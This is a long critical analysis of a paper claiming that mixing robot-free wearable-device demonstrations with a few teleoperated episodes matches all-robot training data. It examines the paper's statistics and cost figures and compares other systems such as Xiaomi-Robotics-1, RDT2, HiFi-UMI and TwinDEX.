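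The paper's summary also claims that the 2,000-hour dataset enables zero-shot transfer to a physical robot. No experiment in the paper trains a policy on the whole dataset. The largest uses 2,000 episodes, or about 39 hours, which is roughly 2% of 2,000 hours.

The closest thing to a test at scale is WALL-OSS-0.5, a model trained on XRZero-G0 recordings, teleoperated recordings and ten public datasets. Without fine-tuning, it completed an average of 82% of an unseen rope-tightening task but only 10% of a towel-folding task, although towel folding is very common in the G0-Dataset. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* doesn't state how many of those recordings went into the model, so the low score can't be used to judge them, but it doesn't support the idea that many robot-free demonstrations are enough on their own.

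## Mixing robot-free and real-robot data, and what it saves

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained policies on robot-free and teleoperated episodes together. They compared three training sets on each of five tasks.

| Training set | Real-robot episodes | Robot-free episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 1:1 mix | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10:1 mix | 50 | 500 | 550 |

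The 1:1 mix is relevant to a laboratory that already has 500 real-robot episodes and wants to know whether adding cheap robot-free data would improve its policy. With the 10:1 mix, the researchers tested whether a laboratory could skip most of the teleoperation. They replaced 450 of the 500 real-robot episodes with 500 robot-free ones, which kept the total close to the baseline's.

Measured by recording time, the proportions are different, because teleoperated episodes are longer. At the speed test's average times for a medium task, the 10:1 mix contains

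500 × 40 s = 20,000 s of robot-free data and 50 × 75 s = 3,750 s of real-robot data,

a ratio of about 5:1.

The order of training could matter too. In their method section, Wang and colleagues describe a two-stage plan in which a model learns first from a large amount of robot-free data and then from a small share of real-robot data. They don't say whether the mixing experiment followed this plan or drew both kinds of episode from one pool. 中金在线 reports that the experiment took place during "post-training", when developers adapt an already trained model to particular tasks.

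### The published results

Wang and colleagues report that the 1:1 mix raised success rates on all five tasks. For example, Wall-OSS's success rate at inserting a flower into a vase rose from 50% with the baseline to 75%. With the 10:1 mix, Wall-OSS equalled the baseline on two tasks, succeeding in 87.5% of attempts at folding a towel and 75% of attempts at picking bananas.

The results for the other two tasks, and for π0 and π0.5, appear only in a chart. In the text, the researchers write that the 10:1 mix can "match or closely approach" the baseline, which implies that it did slightly worse in at least one case. Yet they call the result "Zero-Degradation" in the heading, and in the chart's caption they describe replacing 90% of the real-robot data "without capability loss". Leiphone's reporter goes further and writes that the mix did as well as the baseline or better.

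The text also leaves out the 10:1 result for the flower task. That task is probably a harder test of the mix than towel folding, because the stem has to go into a narrow opening, while a fold a centimetre off may still count as a success.

### Why 50 real-robot episodes might be enough

Wang and colleagues attribute the 10:1 result to "few-shot physical anchoring". They say the robot-free episodes teach the policy the task in varied conditions, and the 50 real-robot episodes then adjust it to the particular robot's motor delays, joint friction and limits of movement.

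Delay is one example. If an arm reaches each commanded position a tenth of a second late and its gripper is moving at 20 centimetres per second, the gripper is always two centimetres behind. Robot-free recordings don't contain this lag, because the recorded position is where the person's hand was. During teleoperation, developers can record both the operator's command and the position the arm reached, so a policy can learn to aim slightly ahead.

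This would also explain why a few episodes are enough. A policy needs many examples of towels because a towel can lie in many different positions, but an arm's delay is much the same in every episode. The 50 real-robot episodes, about an hour of data at 75 seconds each, may be plenty for learning that delay.

Other parts of the explanation are weaker. The researchers say real-robot episodes teach joint limits and singularities, among other things, but the inverse kinematics test has already removed robot-free segments with those problems.

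The real-robot episodes might also help by showing what the robot's arms look like. The head camera films those arms when a policy runs on the robot, but it films a person's arms in robot-free episodes. Only the 50 teleoperated episodes in the 10:1 mix show the robot's arms. Developers could separate this explanation from the physical one about motors by training policies on the wrist cameras alone, which capture much less of the arms. If the 50 episodes helped just as much, the physical explanation would be more likely.

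The published results don't clearly show an anchoring effect. If "Picking Bananas" is the same task as "Grasp Banana" in the earlier tests, then policies trained on robot-free data alone, real-robot data alone and the 10:1 mix all scored 75%, and adding the 50 real-robot episodes didn't improve the score.

Three equal scores could mean that something other than the choice of data was limiting the policy. In that case, training sets of very different value could produce the same score. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, found such a plateau with a low-cost arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. After 25 teleoperated demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts, and after 200 it succeeded in 29. It nearly always reached the ball, and most of its failures came from losing its grip or knocking the ball away. The gripper wasn't the limit, because ACT, a smaller policy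 that Cowling trained from scratch, succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts.

### The missing comparisons

To credit the robot-free data with the 10:1 result, one would need to know how well the 50 real-robot episodes work by themselves. Wang and colleagues report no such test. Cowling's results show why it matters:

| Teleoperated demonstrations | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, successes in 40 attempts | 16 | 28 | 27 | 30 | 29 |
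| ACT, successes in 40 attempts | 1 | 11 | 18 | 37 | 35 |

π0.5 succeeded 27 times in 40 with 50 of these demonstrations alone, and 29 times with 200. If adding 500 robot-free episodes to the 50 demonstrations had also led to 29 successes, the mixture would have matched the result from 200 demonstrations, but with only two more successes than the 50 alone.

The comparison is limited because picking up a ball with one arm is easier than folding a towel with two. Cowling also trained each kind of policy for a fixed number of steps, so π0.5 went through the set of 50 demonstrations about 7.5 times but the set of 200 only about twice. The larger set might have done better with longer training. ACT, which had no prior robot training, clearly needed more than 50 demonstrations.

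Evidence from harder tasks is more favourable to Wang and colleagues. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at Toyota Research Institute pre-trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. When learning to set a breakfast table, the model needed only 15% of the task's demonstrations to beat a policy trained from scratch on all of them. Pre-training therefore reduces the need for new data, as in Cowling's experiment. But on five complex simulated tasks, the pre-trained models did best with all of the task data. If towel folding is more like those tasks, 50 real-robot episodes alone would probably give much worse results than 500, and the robot-free data would be a major reason the gap closed.

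Wang and colleagues would also need to report results for 500 robot-free episodes alone on all five tasks. Their introduction lists training only on robot-free data as one of four regimes they evaluate, but the mixing experiment compares only the other three. With both sets of results, readers could see what each kind of data contributes.

For the 1:1 mix, the missing comparison is with 1,000 real-robot episodes. This mix has twice as much data as the baseline, and more data of almost any relevant kind tends to help. The increase from 50% to 75% triples the odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure, from 1 to 3. In Cowling's experiment, each doubling of real-robot data multiplied the odds by about 3.9 for ACT and 1.4 for π0.5. Starting from 50%, that would lead to

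3.9 / (1 + 3.9) ≈ 80% for ACT and 1.4 / (1 + 1.4) ≈ 58% for π0.5.

So extra real-robot data might have produced a larger or smaller gain than the robot-free data did. It is therefore unclear whether robot-free data contribute something that teleoperation can't, as Wang and colleagues suggest by calling them a "cognitive amplifier". A laboratory that only wants a better policy may not care, since the extra robot-free data are cheap.

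The length of training could also affect the comparison. If both policies trained for the same number of passes over their datasets, the 1:1 policy had twice as much training as the baseline. If both trained for the same number of steps, the 1:1 policy trained on each episode half as often. The paper doesn't state which was the case.

Chance in training also affects results. Cowling trained SmolVLA, another pre-trained model, four times on the same 50 demonstrations, changing only the random numbers used in training. In ten attempts each, the four policies succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times. Copies of π0.5 showed no detectable difference, so the effect varies by model. Training Wall-OSS a second time on each dataset would show how much chance affects the XRZero-G0 results.

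### How much the percentages could be off

As in the grasping tests, Wang and colleagues don't state the number of attempts. 87.5% is seven in eight, so if each attempt counted as either a success or a failure, the total must be a multiple of eight. Eight attempts would also fit the 50% and 75% in the same experiment, but not the 70% and 60% from the flower-arranging test, which may have used a different number. Forty attempts would fit all five figures.

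Eight attempts per policy is therefore only an inference, and it is the least favourable case. The uncertainty would be very large. For the lower end of a 95% interval, one looks for the true success rate p at which a policy would get seven or eight successes only 2.5% of the time:

8p⁷(1 − p) + p⁸ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.47.

The upper end is the rate at which seven or fewer successes would be equally rare:

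1 − p⁸ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.997.

Seven successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true rate from 47% to nearly 100%. The TRI LBM Team's method, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, gives 52% to 97%. With 35 successes in 40 attempts, the interval would be 74% to 95%, as Cowling calculates for ACT.

The identical towel-folding scores are thus only weak evidence that the 10:1 mix performs as well as the baseline. A policy with a true success rate of 70% would succeed in at least seven of eight attempts about a quarter of the time. The 10:1 mix could be 15 or 20 percentage points worse than the baseline and still tie with it by luck, or it could be better. Narrowing the 95% confidence interval for the difference to plus or minus ten percentage points would take about 84 attempts with each policy, at success rates near 87.5%.

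The flower result has the same problem. With eight attempts each, 50% and 75% would be four and six successes. If both policies had a true success rate of 62.5%, their scores would still differ by at least two successes about 44% of the time. With 40 attempts each, the same percentages would be 20 and 30 successes, which is much more convincing but still borderline. Cowling estimates that 40 attempts per policy can't reliably distinguish policies whose success rates are less than about 25 points apart.

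The 1:1 mix has better support from the pattern across tasks. If the extra data made no difference, and ties were impossible, each task would be as likely to get worse as to get better. The chance that all five improved would be

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

That is reasonable evidence that adding 500 robot-free episodes helps, even if the size of the improvement on any one task is uncertain. The same argument doesn't support the 10:1 claim, because showing that two policies are equally good requires ruling out a meaningful difference between them, and a set of roughly equal results doesn't do that.

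Cowling measured how unreliable small tests are by running each of 12 tests twice, with the same policy and the same ten starting positions both times. The two scores differed by two successes in ten on average. One policy had to succeed about six more times in ten than another for the difference to stand out from chance. The recordings also contradicted the score sheet in 27 of 1,340 attempts, and corrections lowered the total number of successes from 473 to 463.

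The TRI LBM Team used 50 attempts per policy for each real-world task and condition. They ran every policy in random order from one arrangement of objects before moving on to the next, so changes in lighting during the day affected all the policies about equally. An overlay on the camera picture helped the evaluators put the objects back in the same places, and the evaluators didn't know which policy they were watching. The team also chose tasks on which they expected success rates of around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. Wang and colleagues mention an automated benchmarking framework in their introduction, but they describe none of these precautions.

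### Whether 10:1 is the best ratio

Wang and colleagues tested two ratios, which is too few to locate an optimum. X Square Robot refers to a "10:1 mixing law", and Leiphone's reporter writes that the researchers found a "golden ratio" through exhaustive experiments. But Wang and colleagues call the 1:1 mix "optimal" in the caption to their pictures of the robots at work.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of the ratio itself, because both mixes contain 500 robot-free episodes and only the number of real-robot episodes changes, from 50 to 500. There is no reason to think the ratio alone determines success. For example, 50 robot-free episodes and five real-robot ones also make a 10:1 mix, but five may be too few to learn even a motor delay.

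At the other extreme, a 10:1 ratio could mean 2,000 hours of robot-free data and 200 hours of teleoperation. The mixing experiment doesn't test this either. Its 500 robot-free episodes, at 40 seconds each, total about 5.6 hours, or 0.3% of the size of the G0-Dataset. Those episodes also showed the task the robot had to do, whereas the dataset contains a few minutes each of many different tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much teleoperation the dataset would replace.

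To study the ratio itself, a researcher has to hold the total amount of data constant. *EMMA* (2025) did this with real robot data and artificial data from a video generation model, and also fixed the number of training steps. It drew each training example from the generated data with probability α and from the real data otherwise, so changing α changed the proportion.

Policies generally did best with half real and half generated data. On a clothes-folding task that is sensitive to changes in appearance, mixing in generated data raised success from 10% to 65%. On a bottle-throwing task, success dropped when 90% of the data was generated. Generated video differs from recordings of people, so the 50% optimum doesn't apply to XRZero-G0. But the results suggest that the best proportion depends on the task, and that for some tasks a share as high as 91%, the proportion of robot-free episodes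 in the 10:1 mix, can be too much.

*EMMA* also shows that the proportion of real-robot data in training can differ from its proportion in the dataset. A developer with 500 robot-free and 50 real-robot episodes could set α to 0.5, so that half the training examples came from a robot. Each real-robot example would then be used far more often than each robot-free one. To copy the 10:1 recipe, a developer needs to know how the software chose its examples, which Wang and colleagues don't report.

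Work at Toyota Research Institute supports the broader idea that other data can make up for a shortage of task data. The TRI LBM Team pre-trained models on different amounts of data, then adapted them to five new tasks in simulation. When the models had only 15% of the new task data, every increase in pre-training data produced a clear improvement, measured over 1,000 attempts per result. The amount of pre-training mattered less when task data was plentiful. However, only 32 of the roughly 1,700 hours of pre-training data came from hand-held UMI grippers, so this is mainly evidence about robot data.

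The main advantage of robot-free data is variety, so a fairer test would also include new surroundings. If the robot was tested where the teleoperators had recorded their episodes, the mixing experiment favored the baseline, and the 10:1 mix might outperform it elsewhere.

### What the 10:1 mix saves

Wang and colleagues estimate that a robot-free episode costs one-twentieth as much as a real-robot one. Counting the cost of one real-robot episode as one unit, the baseline costs 500 units, and the 10:1 mix costs

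500/20 + 50 = 75 units.

That makes it 500/75 ≈ 6.7 times cheaper than the baseline.

| Training set | Cost of robot-free data | Cost of real-robot data | Total | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 500 | 500 | the same |
| 1:1 mix | 25 | 500 | 525 | 5% more |
| 10:1 mix | 25 | 50 | 75 | 6.7 times cheaper |
| 500 robot-free episodes alone | 25 | 0 | 25 | 20 times cheaper |

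A training set is 20 times cheaper than the baseline only if it contains no real-robot data. The 10:1 mix can be at most 10 times cheaper, because its 50 real-robot episodes alone cost a tenth as much as the baseline.

In the body of the paper, the researchers apply the one-twentieth cost figure only to robot-free data, which is consistent with this calculation. In the summary, they apply it to the mixture, which they say matches all-robot data "while reducing acquisition costs by a factor of twenty". X Square Robot's announcement applies the factor of twenty to the amount of real-robot data, which fell only tenfold. 中金在线 and Leiphone both report that combining the two kinds of data cuts the cost to a twentieth, though Leiphone also gives the correct 90% cut in real-robot data in the same sentence.

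The one-twentieth cost estimate is hard to check. Wang and colleagues say that it takes account of equipment maintenance, platform development and "human operational constraints", but they don't give amounts for them. Since XRZero-G0 collects data about twice as fast as teleoperation, an hour of using it would have to cost about a tenth as much. Both methods need a person for that hour, so if the two people earn the same, wages can make up at most about a tenth of the cost of teleoperation. That seems more plausible where wages are low.

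The saving from the 10:1 mix depends on this estimate as follows:

| Cost of a robot-free episode, in units | Cost of the 10:1 mix | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 times |
| 1/20 | 75 | 6.7 times |
| 1/10 | 100 | 5 times |
| 1/2 | 300 | 1.7 times |

Most of the saving would disappear if robot-free data cost half as much as teleoperated data instead of one-twentieth, and half is roughly what the difference in speed alone would give. Rejected recordings reduce the saving much less. If 15% of the robot-free episodes failed the checks and the one-twentieth figure didn't already account for this, a laboratory would have to record 588 episodes to keep 500. The 10:1 mix would then cost about 79 units, a 6.3-fold saving.

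The mix saves a small amount of money on a single task. The baseline's 500 episodes, at 75 seconds each, would cost about $1,220 at $117 per hour, the Chinese price for teleoperated data that Zhang and colleagues cite. The 10:1 mix would cost about $180, saving just over $1,000. A company that wants to teach its robots 3,000 tasks would save about $3 million in total.

A small laboratory may save less than these figures suggest, because it still has to buy or borrow a robot and a teleoperation rig whether it records 50 real-robot episodes or 500. A laboratory that trains robot policies probably has a robot already, though.

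The 1:1 mix also looks like better value than the attention given to the 10:1 mix suggests. Adding 500 robot-free episodes to an existing set of 500 real-robot ones costs 25 units, the same as adding 25 teleoperated episodes. Those 25 teleoperated episodes probably wouldn't raise success at inserting flowers from 50% to 75%, as the robot-free ones did. Even if 1,000 real-robot episodes worked somewhat better than the 1:1 mix, they would cost nearly twice as much.

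The 10:1 mix should be compared with real-robot data alone in a similar test at equal cost. The mix costs 75 units, enough for 75 real-robot episodes. If a policy trained on those episodes did just as well, XRZero-G0 would save nothing on that task. Cowling's results with π0.5 suggest this could happen on a simple pick-and-place task but is less likely for folding towels.

Two-thirds of the 10:1 mix's cost comes from its 50 real-robot episodes. If 25 were enough, the cost would fall to 50 units, a tenfold saving. Wang and colleagues plan more experiments to find how few real-robot episodes are enough.

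## How much real-robot data other robot-free systems use

Other groups that record data with hand-held or worn devices use anywhere from no real-robot data to more than 7,000 hours of it, partly because they use it for different purposes. The 10:1 result is for single tasks with 50 real-robot episodes each, while the largest projects train one model for many tasks.

### Thousands of hours of robot data after pre-training

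Xiaomi, whose investment arm led X Square Robot's April funding round, published a VLA called Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in July 2026. The company pre-trained it on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held UMI grippers and head cameras, about 50 times the reported size of the G0-Dataset. According to the company's page on the model, the recordings come from over 1,700 settings, including homes, shops, factories and outdoor spaces.

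Xiaomi then post-trained the model on about 10,000 hours of other data. More than 7,200 hours came from its own robots, over 1,000 from grippers, and the rest from public robot datasets. At the Chinese price of $117 an hour for teleoperated data, 7,200 hours would cost about $840,000.

This stage was meant to teach the model to follow commands such as "tidy the sofa", because the automatic labels used in pre-training described how each scene changed. It was also meant to teach the model to control whole robots, some of which have wheels and a movable waist. Data from a person holding two grippers doesn't show how fast a robot's base should drive.

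There are about 14 hours of robot-free data for every hour of data from Xiaomi's own robots, or about 11 for every hour of all the robot data. The two kinds of data were never mixed in those proportions, so the ratios are not equivalent to the 10:1 mix, even though the numbers are close. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that 85% of the post-training examples came from the company's own robots and only 5% from grippers.

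To find out what the robot-free data contributed, Xiaomi's engineers pre-trained copies of a five-billion-parameter model on different amounts of it, up to 20,000 hours, and then gave every copy the same post-training. They tested the copies on robots doing four jobs, including putting shoes away and packing a bag. The post-training data included these jobs, but the places and objects in the tests were new to the model.

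| Robot-free pre-training | Success on robots |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

The model's error in predicting movements from unseen gripper recordings also fell as the data grew. With 2,500 or 5,000 hours, the error fell and then rose again during training, a sign that the model had begun to memorise its examples. Larger models predicted movements more accurately, though model size mattered less than the amount of data. They also did better on the robots, where models with about 2.6, 5 and 10.5 billion parameters succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of attempts respectively.

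The 26% result comes close to a comparison missing from the XRZero-G0 paper. The model that scored 26% had no robot-free pre-training, although its post-training included a small share of gripper recordings. The rise from 26% to 75% is good evidence that robot-free recordings help a great deal. But Xiaomi's engineers didn't vary the amount of robot data in this experiment, so it doesn't show how little robot data would have been enough.

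New tasks still needed more robot data. Xiaomi's engineers adapted the finished model to four difficult jobs, including loading a washing machine and refilling a printer, using 36 hours of robot demonstrations, an average of nine hours per job. The 50 real-robot episodes in the 10:1 mix last about an hour, though Xiaomi's jobs were probably harder than folding a towel. The adapted model succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5. With 144 hours of demonstrations, the success rates rose to 85% and 53%. Each job was attempted only ten times, so luck could have affected these results considerably. Success at refilling the printer fell from 70% to 60% with four times the data, a difference of one attempt.

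### Running on a new arm without robot data

In *RDT2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University tried leaving out robot data altogether. They pre-trained a seven-billion-parameter model on more than 10,000 hours of gripper recordings, plus images and text. They built about 100 rugged versions of the UMI gripper and collected data in over 100 homes and a facility with 50 workstations.

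They then ran the model on two types of robot arm, the Franka Research 3 and the UR5e, without further training. The rooms, objects and instruction wording were also new. They made 256 attempts at each of five simple tasks, far more than is usual in this field.

Liu and colleagues write that the success rate "is not high" and show it in a chart. A blog post about the paper, also titled *RDT2* (2026), gives approximate rates of 50% for picking up a named object, 45% for pressing a key, 40% for placing an object, 35% for wiping and 30% for shaking a bottle. With 256 attempts, a rate of 50% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. The criteria for success were fairly lenient. In the wiping task, for example, the robot had to pick up a towel and make a clear wiping motion, but it didn't have to get the surface clean.

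Liu and colleagues didn't test the model on harder skills without further training. They fine-tuned it on 200 demonstrations each of folding a shirt and opening a zip. It then folded shirts in 77% of attempts, compared with 36% for π0.5, and opened the zip in 45%, compared with 13%. It folded kinds of shirt that weren't in the demonstrations in 51% of attempts. The team doesn't say whether the demonstrations came from grippers or from robots.

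The project's web page, *RDT2* (2025), also lists a variant post-trained with "a tiny amount of real-robot data" from the two makes of arm to improve performance on them. The page does not give the amount.

The arms were the only robot hardware that was new to the model. Both robots had the gripper that the hand-held device copies and the same camera as the device. According to the web page, other users should buy that camera and gripper.

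Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the model's training loss L, a measure of its prediction error, depends on its number of parameters N and the amount of data D:

L = 2.11 + 4,375/N^0.44 + 179/D^0.225.

Only the last term shrinks with more data. To halve it, one needs

2^(1/0.225) ≈ 22 times as much data.

So adding robot-free data keeps helping, but each further improvement takes far more recording. The formula predicts only loss, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure how success on a robot changes with the amount of data.

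*RDT2* estimates that robot-free data costs about a tenth as much as teleoperation, including equipment and labour, while Wang and colleagues estimate a twentieth for XRZero-G0.

### Replacing teleoperation for a whole task

Simple AI's engineers made the most direct comparison between robot-free and teleoperated data. They post-trained three models on each kind of data separately to wipe a stain, fold a shirt, put a remote control in a box, and sort fruit and vegetables. Every policy attempted each task 40 times, for a total of 960 attempts.

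| Model | Success with robot-free data | Success with teleoperated data |
|---|---|---|
| StarVLA-QwenPI | 51.3% | 53.8% |
| π0.5 | 77.5% | 74.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 56.9% | 57.5% |

Each percentage is based on 160 attempts, so the test could miss a true difference of about ten points. But the three small gaps don't all favour the same method, and teleoperation had an advantage because its operators, unlike the wearers, had recorded in the room where the robots were tested.

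The robot-free policies had much more data, however. *HiFi-UMI* reports 3,200 robot-free episodes per task and only about 300 teleoperated ones. For the remote control, Simple AI's engineers also trained π0.5 on smaller and larger sets:

| Robot-free episodes | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 40 attempts | 15 | 26 | 28 | 34 | 33 |

About 300 teleoperated episodes led to 31 successes, so matching that result on this task took somewhere between 1,600 and 3,200 robot-free episodes, or roughly five to ten for each teleoperated one.

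If a robot-free episode costs a twentieth as much as a teleoperated one, 3,200 robot-free episodes cost as much as 160 teleoperated ones, which is a saving of less than half compared with 300 teleoperated episodes. If it costs a tenth as much, the 3,200 cost slightly more than the 300. Using no real-robot data is therefore not always cheapest, and a mixture could be better value, though Simple AI's engineers didn't test one. The extra episodes add variety, which should be worth more when the robot has to work in many different rooms.

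The engineers attribute the result to the accuracy of their recordings, but acknowledge that they haven't tested this by deliberately making the recordings worse. Another likely reason is that the robot carried the same gripper and the same four wrist cameras as the wearer, and the policies didn't use the head cameras.

### Four mismatches between a person and a robot

A Leiphone article from 30 September 2026 sorts the differences between collector and robot into gaps in movement, contact, appearance and timing. These gaps help explain why some systems work without real-robot data.

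Human movements don't transfer directly to a robot with different joints. A human hand can bend in ways that a three-fingered robot hand can't, so software has to convert the recorded finger positions, and it may lose the exact angle at which a fingertip pushed a bottle cap. A two-fingered gripper needs almost no conversion, because the recording contains only the gripper's pose and how far it is open. The robot's arm still differs from a person's, so XRZero-G0 uses an inverse kinematics test to remove recordings that the arm can't follow.

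Leiphone's article calls the contact mismatch the easiest gap to overlook and the most damaging. Two people can move a cup along the same path while squeezing it with very different force. If the robot's fingertips are smoother or softer than the ones in the recording, it can repeat the path and still drop the cup. XRZero-G0 reduces the mismatch by using the same gripper designs on the wearer and the robot, but it probably doesn't record force. In the teleoperated episodes, the robot's own motors make the grasps.

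Any camera that sees the person records someone who looks different from the robot. XRZero-G0's head camera has this problem, so the system relies on the real-robot episodes to show the policy the robot's arms. Developers can also edit the video. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes DexUMI, a wearable device whose makers erase the human hand from the video and fill in the gap. Simple AI avoided most of the problem by relying on wrist cameras and identical grippers.

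Timing errors arise when the images, positions and touch readings in a recording are out of sync, and the robot adds its own delays. Measurement can solve this, but identical hardware on the person's hand doesn't. Simple AI's engineers triggered all their sensors with one signal. For two of their three models, they also measured the delay of each sensor on the robot and sent timestamped movement commands to a controller that compensates for delay. Wang and colleagues rely on the 50 real-robot episodes to account for motor delays.

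### TwinDEX's demonstration and its measured comparison

X Square Robot next matched the hardware more closely with TwinDEX, launched on 2 September 2026. TwinDEX is a pair of three-fingered hands with nine degrees of freedom, seven of them active. A person wears one as an exoskeleton, and the other goes on the robot. According to Leiphone, the two have the same joint axes, proportions, contact materials, contact surfaces and appearance, with corresponding touch sensors.

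This should remove most of the mismatches in movement, contact and appearance at the hand, but it doesn't make the robot's arm move like a person's or remove the delay in its motors. For two-handed work, the model mainly learns where one hand is relative to the other, so a change of table or operator matters less.

The company's demonstration video shows a robot doing a chemistry experiment with 24 separate actions in one take. The robot unscrews a bottle, scoops out powder, squeezes a dropper and pours liquid down a glass rod. The policy was trained on a few hundred episodes, all robot-free. But if it started from one of X Square Robot's WALL models, it had already learned from robot recordings of other tasks.

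The video is impressive because many of these steps are hard to do by sight. Glass is difficult for a camera to see, and the neck of the bottle hides the tip of the spoon. But one successful run says little about reliability. If every action succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed in

0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08, or 8% of attempts.

The company could then get such a video by filming about a dozen attempts. If each action succeeded 97% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed about half the time.

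Leiphone's article also treats the video as proof that the policy actually uses touch. To show that, the company would need to run the same tasks without the touch signals. The makers of RealDexUMI, another wearable hand, ran this comparison, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that their average success rate on eight tasks fell from 88.75% to 70% without touch.

X Square Robot's claim to match teleoperation comes from a separate test on several tasks. 赵 (2026), in *自变量发布灵巧操作手TwinDEX 行业首次实现“零真机数据驱动灵巧操作*, reports that the company says robot-free data can replace nearly 100% of teleoperated data. That percentage is the share of data replaced, not a success rate. Leiphone adds that, as the amount of data grew, policies trained on the two kinds of data improved at almost the same rate and ended at similar levels.

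If the two sets contained equal numbers of episodes, each robot-free episode was about as useful as a teleoperated one. That would be a much better ratio than Simple AI found, and a closely matched hand is a plausible reason. But the press accounts omit the success rates and the number of attempts, so this test is weaker evidence than Simple AI's.

*仅数百条无本体数据就让机器人学会灵巧操作，自变量向全球发布 TwinDEX* (中金在线, 2026) claims in its headline that a few hundred robot-free episodes taught a robot dexterous manipulation. That number comes from the chemistry demonstration and doesn't show that a few hundred episodes are enough for reliable work on other tasks.

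The company also reports collecting data 5.3 times as fast as with teleoperation, compared with about twice as fast for XRZero-G0. The larger gain is believable because teleoperating several robot fingers is harder than opening and closing a gripper. The survey of robot hands describes another exoskeleton, mechanically linked to a passive robot hand, that was 2.4 to 8 times as fast as teleoperation, depending on the task.

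### The price of matched hardware

A closer match makes the data less useful for other robots. If X Square Robot moved a joint or added a finger to TwinDEX, the joint angles and video in existing recordings would no longer match the hand. Another laboratory with a different robot hand would have to convert the movements, and some of the mismatches would return.

A trained policy is easier to move to a new arm than to a new hand. RealDexUMI ran one policy on three arms, and Liu and colleagues ran RDT2 on two. Both kept the part that touched the objects the same.

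Recordings from two-fingered grippers are probably the easiest to share between robots, because many robots have such a gripper and all of them can represent its movement as a pose and an opening. Xiaomi used its recordings to train a model for both fixed arms and mobile robots. But a simple gripper limits the tasks that can be recorded. Liu and colleagues left out tasks that required five-finger dexterity or involved contact with water or heat. XRZero-G0's data are fairly general, but its camera views and gripper shapes match X Square Robot's own machines best.

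A company that makes both the wearable device and the robot may not mind the restriction. Sunday, a robotics company, collects data with $200 gloves that match its robot's hand in geometry and sensors. It reports about ten million episodes from more than 2,000 contributors, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*. The restriction is a bigger drawback for an open dataset like X Square Robot's, which is meant to help laboratories with many kinds of robot.

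### Whether one ratio fits all systems

The other systems don't point to a general rule for mixing data, although Wang and colleagues suggest there is one when they ask for the "optimal quantitative mixing strategy" under the label "Data Mixing Laws".

| System | Robot-free data | Real-robot data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRZero-G0, 10:1 mix | 500 episodes per task | 50 episodes per task | Equal to 500 real-robot episodes on two tasks |
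| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | more than 100,000 hours | more than 7,200 hours, plus public datasets | 75% in new places, in a test with 20,000 robot-free hours |
| RDT2 | more than 10,000 hours | none | About 30% to 50% on simple tasks |
| HiFi-UMI | 3,200 episodes per task | none in post-training | Within 3.1 points of about 300 teleoperated episodes |
| TwinDEX | a few hundred episodes in the demonstration | none for the task | One 24-step video; success rates not given |

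Three of these systems used no real-robot data for the tasks in the table. Their results range from occasionally picking things up to roughly matching teleoperation, and the proportion of robot data can't explain that range. RDT2 had no demonstrations from the test rooms or with the test objects, while the HiFi-UMI policies had thousands of episodes of the same task. Simple AI's robot also had four wrist cameras and carefully measured delays.

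Wang and colleagues and Xiaomi's engineers each tested only two amounts of real-robot data while keeping the robot-free data fixed. The results fit better with the idea that the need for robot data depends on what the robot-free recordings leave out. If the recordings lack only the delay of one arm's motors, an hour of robot data may be enough whether the developer has 500 robot-free episodes or 50,000, and the best ratio of robot-free to robot data would keep rising as the robot-free dataset grew. If they lack a whole kind of movement, such as driving a wheeled base around a sofa, the developer will need more robot data for every new job that depends on that movement.
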